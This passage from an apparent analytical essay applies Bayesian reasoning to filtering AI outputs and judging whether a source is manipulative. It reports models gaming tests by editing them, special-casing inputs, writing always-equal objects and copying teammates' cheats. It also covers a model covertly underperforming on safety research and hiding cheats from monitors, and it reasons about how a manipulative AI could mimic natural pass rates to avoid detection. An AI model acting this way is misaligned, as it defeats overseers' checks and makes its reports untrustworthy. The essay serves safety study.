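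### What the number of attempts reveals

For a shared cause, the evidence is in how long it took to get a passing output. If a source passes with probability a on each attempt, the probability that its first success comes on attempt k is

(1 − a)ᵏ⁻¹ × a

Dividing this probability for the manipulative source by the one for the natural source gives the update factor:

50 × (0.5/0.99)ᵏ⁻¹

The table shows the factor for the pass rates above, and what happens to a 10% prior probability of manipulation.

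| Attempt that first passes | Update factor | Chance that the source is manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 85% |
| 2 | 25 | 74% |
| 3 | 12.8 | 59% |
| 4 | 6.4 | 42% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 27% |
| 6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 7 | 0.83 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1% |

A success on the first attempt is strong evidence of manipulation, because a natural source would need 100 attempts on average. Each failure before the first success roughly halves the factor by which that success multiplies the odds of manipulation, and a first success on the seventh attempt or later favours the natural source.

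Sometimes a user knows only the maximum number of draws and that at least one output passed. The factor is then 10.4 for a maximum of ten draws, 1.6 for a hundred, and one if there is no limit. A laboratory that publishes a winning result without mentioning the failures therefore withholds most of the evidence about a shared cause. *A selection bias conflict and frequentist versus Bayesian viewpoints* raises the similar question of whether a drug company that publishes only the experiments with few failures should reveal all its experiments. In Senn's analysis of related drugs, the other drugs' results affect the estimate for the best one, but once those results are known, knowing that it came first adds no further information.

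An honest model that is very good at the task might also succeed quickly. If it passes half the time, as the manipulative one does, the number of attempts can't distinguish them. The factor of 50 applies only when the alternative is a natural source that passes 1% of the time. A user who underestimates how often honest models pass will therefore overestimate the odds of manipulation after a quick success.

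A manipulative source can also imitate the natural rate by failing on purpose 99% of the time. Each possible number of attempts then has the same probability under both sources, so the count is no evidence of which one the user has. A shared source loses very little by doing this if the user keeps sampling until something passes, since the accepted output will still be its own. A per-sample source loses more, because if it passes only as often as natural sources do, its share of accepted outputs is no higher than its share of all outputs.

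A manipulative source needs only a rough idea of the natural pass rate to imitate it. Suppose the manipulative source passes 2% of the time and the natural source 1%. If the source is manipulative, each attempt provides about 0.006 bits of evidence of that on average, so gathering ten bits takes about 1,800 attempts. Around 36 of those would pass, and a user who reads each passing output as it arrives may be harmed long before detecting the source.

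Real models may combine the two kinds of cause. For example, all the answers from a model trained on insecure code shared that training, but only some of them were misaligned. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is tainted, that a fifth of a tainted model's outputs are manipulative, and that all other outputs are natural. The pass rates are still 50% and 1%.

A user who assumes that each output has an independent 2% chance of being manipulative would multiply the odds by 50 and conclude that an accepted output has a 50.5% chance of being manipulative. This is correct if the first attempt passes. But if the user samples until an output passes and forgets how many attempts it took, the chance that the model is tainted stays at 10%. In a tainted model, 93% of accepted outputs are manipulative, so the chance that the accepted output is manipulative is 9.3%.

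Filtering changes which of a model's characters produces the output the user sees, and the number of attempts before one passes is evidence about whether the model is tainted. A tainted model passes 10.8% of the time and an untainted one 1%. A pass on the first attempt raises the probability that the model is tainted from 10% to 55%, while a first pass on the 24th attempt or later lowers it below 10%.

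### Adding noise before selecting

Statisticians can often draw better conclusions by adding random noise before they select. In *Selective inference with a randomized response* (Tian and Taylor, 2015), a researcher adds a random number to an estimate and, if the sum exceeds the cutoff, reports the original estimate without the noise. Because the researcher generates the noise, they know its exact distribution and can account for it when correcting for selection.

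A noisy cutoff makes passing less informative and leaves more information in the estimate. An estimate of 2.1 that passes a sharp cutoff of 2 has a most likely true value of −7.8. If the laboratory adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 before applying the cutoff, the most likely true value is 1.3. Estimates below 2 can now pass too, so an estimate just above 2 no longer suggests an extreme error.

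Adding noise to the selection step can also help when samples are large. Suppose the true average is −0.5, and researchers report their sample average only if it is clearly positive. However much data they collect, every reported average will be wrong. If they add suitable random noise to the average before checking it, an average close to −0.5 will occasionally pass because the noise was large. Tian and Taylor prove that reported averages then converge to the truth as the sample grows, and find that tests have more power to detect real effects. *Post-ADC Inference* (2026), which deals with data that researchers collect in response to earlier results, uses noise in the same way to avoid confidence intervals of unstable length.

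Data fission splits a single measurement into a part for selection and a part for inference. *Data fission* (2021) compares it to dividing a data set in two, except that the information can be divided in any proportion. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (2026) sets out the steps for a normal measurement y with true value θ and known variance d:

1. Draw random noise e from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance d.
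2. Use the noisy copy y + e to decide what to report.
3. Draw conclusions from the distribution of y given that copy, which is normal with mean (y + e + θ)/2 and variance d/2.

In this case, the method works because the difference y − e is independent of the sum y + e, so choosing by the sum doesn't bias the difference. Suppose an output's measured score y is 2.4 and the added noise e is 0.6. The user ranks the output by 3.0 and, if it ranks first, estimates its true score as 1.8. On average this estimate is correct, even for the top-ranked of a thousand outputs. However, the estimate has twice the variance of the original measurement, and the noisy ranking is more likely to miss the best output.

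The method depends on knowing the variance of the original errors. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) treats this requirement as a serious practical obstacle. If the user adds noise with the wrong variance, the sum and the difference are no longer independent, and some of the winner's curse returns.

Russo and Zou randomize the selection itself, picking each result with a probability that rises exponentially with its score. Their simulation mixed 1,000 real effects of equal size with 100,000 null ones and selected 100 results. When the real effects were large enough to stand out clearly, randomized selection found them about as reliably as taking the top 100, with much less bias. When they were medium-sized, it still reduced the bias but picked more null results.

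These guarantees assume that the data don't change in response to the procedure. A patient's blood pressure is the same whether or not the statistician plans to add noise to the reading. But a manipulative source could change what it writes once it knows how the user will select, so randomizing against such a source needs a separate argument.

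## Filtering with an imperfect test

A real test rejects some good outputs and accepts some bad ones. "Bad" can mean incorrect, dishonest or written by a manipulative source, and the arithmetic is the same in each case. Let p be the share of good outputs in the base distribution, t the probability that a good output passes, and f the probability that a bad one passes. Among accepted outputs,

odds of bad to good = (1 − p)/p × f/t

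The first factor is the odds before the test, and the second is the update factor. The number of draws doesn't appear in either factor. A user who keeps sampling is more likely to find an output that passes, but has no more reason to trust it.

Suppose one program in ten is correct, and a test passes every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. The odds of wrong to correct among accepted programs are 9 × 0.05, or 0.45 to 1, so 31% of them are wrong. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a correct output after N draws, if the user picks at random among those that pass:

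P(correct) = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

Here a = tp is the chance that one draw is correct and passes, and s = tp + f(1 − p) is the chance that it passes, correct or not. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one draw passes, which rises from 14.5% with one draw to 79% with ten and nearly 100% with a hundred. The ratio a/s is the share of passes that are correct, and it is 69% regardless of the number of draws.

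To raise that share to 99% without improving the base distribution, the user would need a test that is 891 times as likely to pass a correct program as a wrong one. If a test never accepts a bad output, as with a proof checker, rejecting good outputs only means that the user has to draw more of them. But if the test in the example rejected half of the correct programs, the share of passing programs that are correct would drop from 69% to 53%.

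### Resampling code

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this on short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed the ordinary tests in the HumanEval benchmark, then checked them with a much larger set of tests. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For some models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of draws would have let them match GPT-4o.

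Stroebl and colleagues also found that programs that passed on later attempts were less often correct than those that passed on early ones. This is consistent with the formula, which describes a single task with fixed pass rates, because tasks differ in difficulty. They fitted a simple model to the results of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and each attempt at them is correct 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and each attempt at them is correct 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

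With these figures, 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong. The share is 42% for those that first pass on the second attempt and 58% on the third, and it approaches 63% after that. It rises because each failure makes it more likely that the task is hard, and difficulty affects every attempt at a task. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the user should stop after two attempts. When a wrong program did four times as much harm, Stroebl and colleagues found a best limit of five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted.

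Newer models don't remove the problem. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are harder for the tests to catch, but it makes fewer of them. With hypothetical accuracy rates of 10% for Vicuna and 90% for GPT-4o, about 12% of Vicuna's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with about 3% of GPT-4o's.

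f therefore depends on the author as well as the test. A laboratory that measures a test's error rate on one model's mistakes can't assume the same rate for a better model, let alone for one that is trying to pass.

Tests that give a score are easier to adjust. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. With 16 of the reward models, the larger model's wrong answers cleared a fixed threshold more often. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Setting thresholds this way requires answers already known to be correct, which are hard to get for open research questions.

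### Asking more judges

One remedy for a weak test is to apply several, but their bits of evidence add up only if they make their mistakes independently. Language models used as judges often don't. Iyengar examined eight such judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a third of the answers were each accepted by at least six of the judges.

On these problems, a judge chosen at random accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. Acceptance therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by 1.84, which is 0.88 bits of evidence. A majority vote of nine such calls accepted 95.5% of correct answers and 53.4% of wrong ones, which gives 0.84 bits. Acceptance by the majority was slightly weaker evidence than acceptance by one judge because the vote amplified a mistake that most of the judges shared.

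More votes help when they increase the acceptance of correct answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine votes reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%, which adds about half a bit. With 64 candidate answers to choose from, the final answer was correct 4.8 percentage points more often.

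A user could instead require all the judges to agree. That would remove more wrong answers, but not the ones that fool every judge, and those would make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes.

### Keeping the highest score

Unlike a pass-or-fail filter, best-of-n has a standard that rises with the number of draws, n. Iyengar proves that, as n grows, the chance that the selected output is correct approaches the share of correct outputs at the very top of the score range. A scoring method can be right on average and still give its highest scores to bad outputs.

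Suppose 1% of outputs exploit a flaw in a reward model and always outscore the rest. If the user keeps the highest-scoring output, it will be one of these 1% of the time with one draw, 9.6% with ten, 63% with a hundred and almost certainly with a thousand. A filter that accepted all of these outputs and a tenth of the others would return one of them 9% of the time, however long the user sampled.

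The standard early measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its labels. They then kept the answers that a smaller model scored highest and checked how the large one scored them. For best-of-n, the gain in the large model's score followed

gain = d × (α − βd)

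where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, and α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The gain is greatest at d = α/2β. It returns to zero at twice that value of d, which is four times the KL divergence.

The decline is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the best result came at n = 100, the formula would predict a return to zero at about five million draws. Drawing moderately more samples than the optimum may therefore do little harm if the formula holds. But the formula describes ordinary errors in a learned score. A source that had found a flaw like the one in the example above could cause a much faster decline.

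*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n can do well with the right n, but that reward hacking can degrade its results when n is too large. It also proposes a more cautious rule whose guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows.

In later results, the better way to select answers depended on the subject. Iyengar tested a combined score, built from many judges and reward models, by always submitting the answer it ranked first. On the mathematics problems, 86% to 93% of the submitted answers were correct, compared with about 81% when judges accepted or rejected each answer. On GPQA, only about 43% were correct, compared with 46% to 49% when using a single judge's verdict. A user who had tested the combined score only on mathematics would have chosen the worse method for science. The score itself would not have revealed the mistake, because it can keep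 rising while accuracy falls, as the earlier experiment showed.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

In most experiments, somebody has to decide whether an output passed honestly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In some tasks they changed a single expected answer, for example requiring a function to return 3 where the instructions imply 2. In others they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any program that passed had to be a cheat.

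In the notation above, p is zero, so all the accepted outputs are bad however many are drawn. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks with one changed answer that came from real software projects, but on only 2.9% of those from programming contests. Models cheated by editing the tests or by recognising a test's input and returning the answer needed to pass. Some wrote objects that would compare as equal to anything. Others counted how many times a test had called their code, so that the code could return different answers for the same input.

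On contest tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the most loosely worded prompt, but 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and report a flawed test. On the software projects, giving GPT-5 a way to hand the task back to a human reduced its cheating from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating for all the models tried, but lowered their scores on the ordinary tasks.

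Letting models resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised average cheating on the software tasks with conflicting tests from 33% to 38%. This differs from resampling, where each draw starts afresh and the pass rates stay fixed, because an agent that reads its test results can learn how to pass.

Some tasks assumed to be valid were not. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 software tasks with one changed answer and 66 of 348 with conflicting tests because the altered test files were broken. Some wouldn't compile, and others lacked a file they needed. The original rates for that half of the benchmark are therefore approximate. The contest half had only one broken task in each set of 103.

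Newer models still cheat, at very different rates. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, November 2026) reported results for three current Claude models on the impossible contest tasks. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7%, Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. Zhong and colleagues had found that stronger models generally cheated more, but here Sonnet, the mid-range model, cheated most. The two studies used different setups, so their results don't show whether cheating has become more or less common overall.

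An agent's surroundings can affect whether it cheats as much as the choice of model does. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test and forbade them to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone, but 94% of agents cheated when they could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

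When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this and saw no teammate's work. In another test, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and the record nearly always labelled the cheat as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still copied it. A laboratory that shows its agents the filter's past decisions may therefore be raising f.

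### Cheating on ordinary benchmarks

An agent can pass an ordinary benchmark honestly, so a high pass rate could come from skill or from cheating. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI used language-model judges to read the full records of passing attempts. An attempt counted as a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited the evaluation. In many violations, the agent found the reference solution in a project's version history.

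On the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, the results for tasks that the compared models had passed were:

| Model | Passed tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

These rates are shares of accepted work, so they directly measure how far a pass could be trusted. They don't cleanly rank the models, because Luo and colleagues didn't give them all the same access to the network and version history. The models also passed different sets of tasks, and a model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, which removes the task from its total. However, on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the rates were 67% for Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1, so most of the improvement remains.

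Cheating can make a measurement almost useless. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time the task takes a person. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate for Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

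Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Reading the record of an attempt works better, but it gets harder on longer tasks. Language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheats that Zhong and colleagues collected on contest tasks, but only 42% to 65% of those on software projects. One monitor accepted a cheat because the model had described it as preserving compatibility with older code.

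### Discarding failures and training against the test

Vaid's agents behaved differently once they knew what would be accepted. Training can push a model in the same direction, and further, because it adjusts the model until it passes the test. The alignment researcher Matt MacDermott used a simple example to explain why this differs from discarding models that fail.

Suppose a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, but only 10% of the resulting models are aligned. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If the developer trains models without using the test and discards those that fail, Bayes' rule gives

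(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

Half of the models that pass are aligned. The overall pass rate is 18%, so the developer needs 5.6 complete training runs on average to get a model that passes.

The developer could instead penalise the model during training whenever it fails the test. MacDermott assumes that a small change is enough to make a failing misaligned model pass, so training would probably make that change and leave the model misaligned. If nearly every model ends up passing, the test no longer separates aligned models from misaligned ones, and a model that passes has the original 10% chance of being aligned. MacDermott notes that this figure is a guess about how training behaves, whereas the figure for filtering follows from the assumptions.

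MacDermott compares the two methods to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence, and the first who can do it probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize. The first person to read it gets a translation from a chatbot and collects the money. Alice and Bob use the same test, but Bob's candidates know about it in advance and have a reason to prepare.

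Even Alice's method needs a good test and a reasonable share of good candidates. If 1% of models are aligned and they pass only twice as often as misaligned ones, the chance that a passing model is aligned is 2/(2 + 99), or about 2%. A pass provides only one bit of evidence. A developer could combine several such tests, and a model that passed seven independent ones would have a 56% chance of being aligned. But the results for language-model judges suggest that independent tests may be hard to find.

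One objection is that the training ideas may succeed or fail together. In an invented version of the example, there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy and half of all models are aligned, and an 80% chance that it is hard and none are. On average, 10% of models are still aligned, and if the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first pass comes on the third attempt, the chance is only 25%, and on the fifth it is about 10%, because each failure makes it more likely that alignment is hard. If a developer kept trying until a model passed but lost count of the attempts, the chance that the model is aligned would be 18%.

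MacDermott accepted the point about correlation but replied that testing matters when some ideas work and others don't, and that such a mix is likely even if alignment is fairly easy. The invented figures support both sides. In the easy case, the test raises the chance from 50% to 90%, and in the hard case no amount of discarding helps.

Another published reply argued that training against a test is sometimes better than discarding the models that fail it. Training affects both factors in the formula, the share of aligned models and the ratio of pass rates. Suppose training against the test makes it useless but raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. The developer then has a 60% chance of getting an aligned model, compared with 50% from discarding failures. If the share rises only to 30%, discarding is better.

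The reply suggested that a test might be most useful early in training, when a model is too weak to fake its answers and its values are still forming. By the end of training, every model may be able to pass, but more of them may be aligned. The reply also warned that training can make a test worse than useless. If a test penalises models for admitting mistakes, a mostly honest model may fail it while a dishonest one learns to admit nothing.

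The reply is right that no general rule favours discarding models that fail the test over training against it. But a developer can calculate the benefit of discarding from measured pass rates. The benefit of training depends on how many models it actually aligned, and the test can't measure that once every model passes. The developer needs a second test that wasn't used in training.

With the original figures, a developer who can afford only three training runs has a 55% chance that none of the resulting models passes. The developer may then be tempted to adjust the last model until it passes. The reply recommended using the failures to learn which training ideas are bad and dropping those ideas, which makes better use of expensive runs than drawing again from the same list.

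In practice, discarding and training overlap, as MacDermott acknowledged. Developers look at test results when deciding what to try next, so some information about the test gets into later models. The same happens when automated researchers can see a leaderboard and revise their methods to raise their scores. Discarding also becomes training if developers train the next model on the outputs that passed. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained with feedback from imperfect tests may learn to exploit those tests' flaws.

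### Judging research

Code has tests, and some alignment methods have benchmarks, but automated research offers many ways to get a good score without a sound result. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven AI agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them, such as near-duplicates that leak information about the answers. Judges classified the final solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. Instructions that stressed valid results lowered the average by only 6.2 percentage points.

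The designers of those tasks knew where the shortcuts were, but a reviewer of a new research proposal must judge whether the idea is good without such knowledge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures this ability by asking a model to choose the better of two AI safety proposals and comparing its choice with experts' labels. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

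In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Better general abilities had not made the models better at judging research, at least as this test measures it.

We can convert these accuracies into bits. The model picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time, so its choice multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5, which is 0.58 bits. The human is right 77% of the time, which gives 1.74 bits. Going from a 10% chance to a 90% chance takes 6.3 bits, which is about eleven independent judgements from the model or four from the human. Eleven copies of one model would not be independent, since they would tend to choose the same bad proposals.

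Even the 0.58 bits are uncertain. With 92 pairs, random guessing has a standard error of about five percentage points, so 60% is about two standard errors above chance. The experts' labels may also be wrong, and a preference for one proposal over another is weak evidence about whether its author is honest. A manipulative author who knew what the judges liked could win such comparisons more often than an honest one, and then each win would raise the odds of manipulation.

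A source can also do harm by withholding good work. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The same model had no confirmed violations in the audit by Luo and colleagues, so its clean record on a coding benchmark did not guarantee honest effort elsewhere.

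OpenAI gave models matched coding tasks, presented as either safety research or AI capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Astra's lower completion rate on safety tasks was associated with ethical doubts, and OpenAI said that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

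The gap is hard to notice because it is small. If a model completes 16% of items when it tries and 10% when it holds back, one completed item favours honest effort by a factor of 1.6, or 0.68 bits. One failed item favours holding back by a factor of only 1.07, or 0.10 bits. If the model is holding back, each item supplies on average about 0.02 bits of evidence for that, so ten bits would take about 460 independent items.

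That calculation also assumes that the laboratory knows the 16% figure. OpenAI could estimate it because it had the same kind of task in two framings, but a new safety problem usually has no second framing for comparison. Filtering finished research doesn't help here, because solutions the model abandoned never reach the filter.

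## Choosing the condition at random

In the examples so far, the user kept to one condition, so a manipulative source that foresaw it could prepare for it. Choosing the condition at random makes this preparation harder. But a manipulative AI, unlike a statistician's data, could adapt to the randomization, which may cancel some of the benefit.

### Jermyn's proposal and Lucassen's reply

Jermyn suggested picking the condition at random in a comment on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*. Suppose a user has ten plans that would all lead to good research, and picks one at random. An AI that works out all ten can still only guess which one the user picked, so the update factor falls from 1/c to at most 0.1/c, where c is the condition's natural probability. Jermyn thought there might be far more than ten such plans. For example, any of 1,000 weather patterns might push the politics of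 the predicted world in a useful direction.

The post had already listed randomizing as an open question and expressed doubt that it could achieve much. Lucassen illustrated this with an example. A helpful event has a natural probability of 1/4, so conditioning on it has an update factor of 4. Suppose instead there are four such events, all mutually exclusive, and the user picks one at random. The AI guesses the pick correctly a quarter of the time, and natural worlds match it a quarter of the time, so the update factor is 1. But the user gains no extra help, because the four events cover every possibility and one of them would have happened without any condition.

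Lucassen then lowered the natural probability of each event to 1/8. The AI still guesses correctly a quarter of the time, which gives a factor of (1/4)/(1/8), or 2. The user could instead have required that any one of the four events happen. The AI can meet that condition every time and natural worlds meet it half the time, so the factor is again 2. Naming a single event that the AI could foresee would have given a factor of 8, so the lottery and the broader condition each reduce the factor from 8 to 2.

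The lottery does no better because it makes the condition harder to meet for natural worlds too. They meet the user's pick only by chance, and picking at random does not raise that chance.

Jermyn accepted the argument and concluded that the user should choose the least specific condition that achieves the goal. Lucassen agreed, but wanted a rigorous proof before abandoning the idea, because more complicated cases might still offer a benefit without a downside.

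### A proof

The exchange ended without a proof. The one below is new and comes from neither Jermyn nor Lucassen.

Let C₁, …, C_N be equally useful conditions, and let U be the condition that at least one of them holds. P stands for probabilities in natural worlds. The user draws condition C_i with probability r_i and conditions the model on it. The AI knows the list of conditions but not which one the user drew.

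One thing the AI can do is imitate natural worlds in which U holds. It picks one of their histories at random, with the same probabilities as in nature, and stages it. Since C_i can't hold unless U does, the AI then meets C_i with probability

P(C_i | U) = P(C_i) / P(U)

Dividing by the natural probability P(C_i) gives the update factor, 1/P(U). It is the same for every condition on the list and doesn't depend on r_i, so no choice of lottery can lower it. An AI that seeks influence would give up imitation only for a strategy that works better. If the AI can always meet the union, the union's factor is also 1/P(U), so the lottery can't give a lower factor than the union against such an AI.

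If the conditions are exclusive, a lottery can do equally well. Let m_i be the probability that the AI meets C_i. As before, these probabilities add up to at most one. Suppose the user draws each condition in proportion to its natural probability, so that r_i = P(C_i)/P(U). The average update factor is then

Σ r_i × m_i / P(C_i) = Σ m_i / P(U) ≤ 1/P(U)

The AI can't raise the average factor above 1/P(U), whatever it does. It also can't raise the average risk of manipulation above the union's worst case, because each further increase in the factor adds less to that risk.

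The chance of manipulation depends on how often the user draws each condition. Suppose two exclusive conditions have natural probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, so the union's factor is 2. If the user tosses a fair coin to choose between them, the AI can always stage the rarer one. The factor is then 10 when the coin picks that condition and zero when it picks the other. With prior odds of 1 to 999, the average chance of manipulation is 0.50%, compared with 0.20% for the union. Drawing the more common condition 80% of the time brings the average chance back to 0.20%.

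A user who filters outputs and draws a new condition with each one should instead give every condition the same chance. The more common conditions will pass the filter more often, so they will appear in the right proportion among the accepted outputs.

Choosing a condition at random can be much worse than using the union if one world can satisfy several conditions. Suppose four independent events each have a natural probability of 1/8, and the AI can stage them all together. It then meets whichever condition the user draws, and the factor is 8. The union has a natural probability of 41% and a factor of only 2.4. The user can fix the lottery by requiring that the chosen event happens and no earlier event on the list does. These stricter conditions exclude one another and have the same union, so a lottery with the right proportions also has a factor of 2.4.

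### A thousand weather patterns

Jermyn gave no probabilities for the 1,000 weather patterns. Suppose each has a natural probability of one in a million, no two can occur together, and the AI can control the weather. The last column of the table assumes prior odds of 1 to 999.

| Condition | AI's chance of meeting it | Natural chance | Update factor | Chance of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
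| One pattern that the AI foresees | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| One of the 1,000, drawn at random | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Any of the 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

The lottery is much better than a single predictable pattern, but the user could get the same improvement by accepting any pattern on the list. Adding patterns to the list lowers the factor for both methods. With 100,000 useful patterns, the factor would be 10. But one natural world in ten would then have suitable weather, so the user would be asking for something fairly common.

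In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a discussion of the malign prior, a critic pointed out that intelligence doesn't help anyone guess an unknowable value, because the value's entropy, the amount of randomness in it, limits how well anyone can do. A fair draw from 1,000 patterns has 9.97 bits of entropy. A natural world needs 19.93 bits of luck to match the drawn pattern, so the AI keeps an advantage of 9.97 bits, which is the factor of 1,000 in the table.

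The critic also doubted that a goal-directed agent would act at random. In the critic's example, an agent choosing between a sure reward of 0.9 and an even chance of 0 or 1 wouldn't toss a coin and then act as if it had learned the gamble's outcome. The reply was that randomizing is one of the available strategies, so an agent that looks for the best strategy should do at least as well as one that randomizes. The same reply supports the step in the proof where the AI imitates natural worlds.

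Lucassen's four events, each with a probability of 1/8, show when imitation is worthwhile. Suppose the prior odds of manipulation are even. If manipulative AIs spread themselves equally over the four events, the chance of manipulation is 67% whichever event the user draws. If they all stage the first event, the chance is 89% when the user draws that event and zero otherwise, which averages 22%. With prior odds of 1 to 999, the average is about 0.2% for both strategies, so an AI would gain almost nothing by spreading.

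### Where the result fails

The proof assumes that the AI knows the list. Suppose instead that it thinks the user might ask for any of 10,000 equally likely weather patterns, which include the 1,000 on the real list, and spreads itself evenly over them. It then produces the drawn pattern one time in 10,000, so the factor drops from 1,000 to 100. The factor is also 100 for the union, which accepts any listed pattern, because the AI produces one a tenth of the time and natural worlds do so one time in a thousand. Keeping the list secret therefore lowers the factor, but drawing a pattern from it at random doesn't lower it further.

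The AI may also be unable to imitate natural worlds. Perhaps it can stage only some of the conditions, or it stages just one, on a guess. With exclusive conditions and the right proportions, the lottery's average factor still equals the union's, but its average risk can be lower. In the example with even prior odds, when every AI staged the first event, the risk was 22% for the lottery and would have been 67% for the union. This is the kind of free value that Lucassen thought might exist, though it depends on the AI guessing badly. A user who knows which condition the AI can stage should leave it off the list.

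In practice, the user may be unable to write the union as a single query. Lucassen and Hubinger imagined prompts made of invented press statements, news articles and research papers, and it is hard to write a realistic weather report that leaves open which of a thousand patterns occurred. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn sometimes defined a condition as a list joined with "or", but a model may treat such a list as an instruction rather than an event. Hubinger and colleagues suggest using a second model as a test, for example by requiring that it detect a dog in an image instead of supplying a particular picture of a dog. A filter could also accept any pattern on the list, which would take 1,000 draws on average in natural worlds.

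If none of these works, a lottery over separate prompts is a good substitute for the union. With the right proportions, it gives the same mix of natural outputs. The user needs the model's own probability estimates to set those proportions, and the AI could exploit errors in the estimates, as it could exploit the fair coin.

### Chance events that nobody can influence

This assumes that the AI can stage the conditions. If it can't, as with Jermyn's hundred days of weather, the user doesn't need a lottery. Lucassen and Hubinger ask whether a user could exploit chance events that are designed to be beyond anyone's control. The user could have people promise to do something unlikely if a billion-sided die lands on 1, and then condition on that roll instead of on what the people do.

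Conditioning on the roll applies 29.9 bits of selection. But if nobody can influence the die, the roll is equally likely under every source, so the update factor is one. In the predicted world, people do the unlikely thing simply because they promised to.

The user still has to condition on people making the promise and keeping it. If people in natural worlds do both half the time and a manipulative AI could ensure both, this conditioning doubles the odds of a manipulative AI. The method also works only for things people can decide. Researchers can promise to stop using predictive models if they roll a 1, but they can't promise that their next proof will be correct. The user therefore has to know beforehand which human decision would help.

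Hubinger and colleagues consider this method for a different problem, predictions that affect what they predict. If a model forecasts that a share price will fall, people who read the forecast may sell and drive the price down. Conditioning on a world where nobody reads the forecast would avoid this, but people seldom ignore a powerful model, so the condition could be evidence of a manipulative AI. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that people commit to ignoring the forecast if a quantum random number generator produces a certain number. The user then conditions on that number.

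They compare this to a design in Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) for an AI that answers questions. Occasionally, a random event hides the answer from everyone, and an automated system later scores it against what happened. Otherwise, the AI receives no reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. It can therefore earn a reward only by predicting a world where nobody sees its answer.

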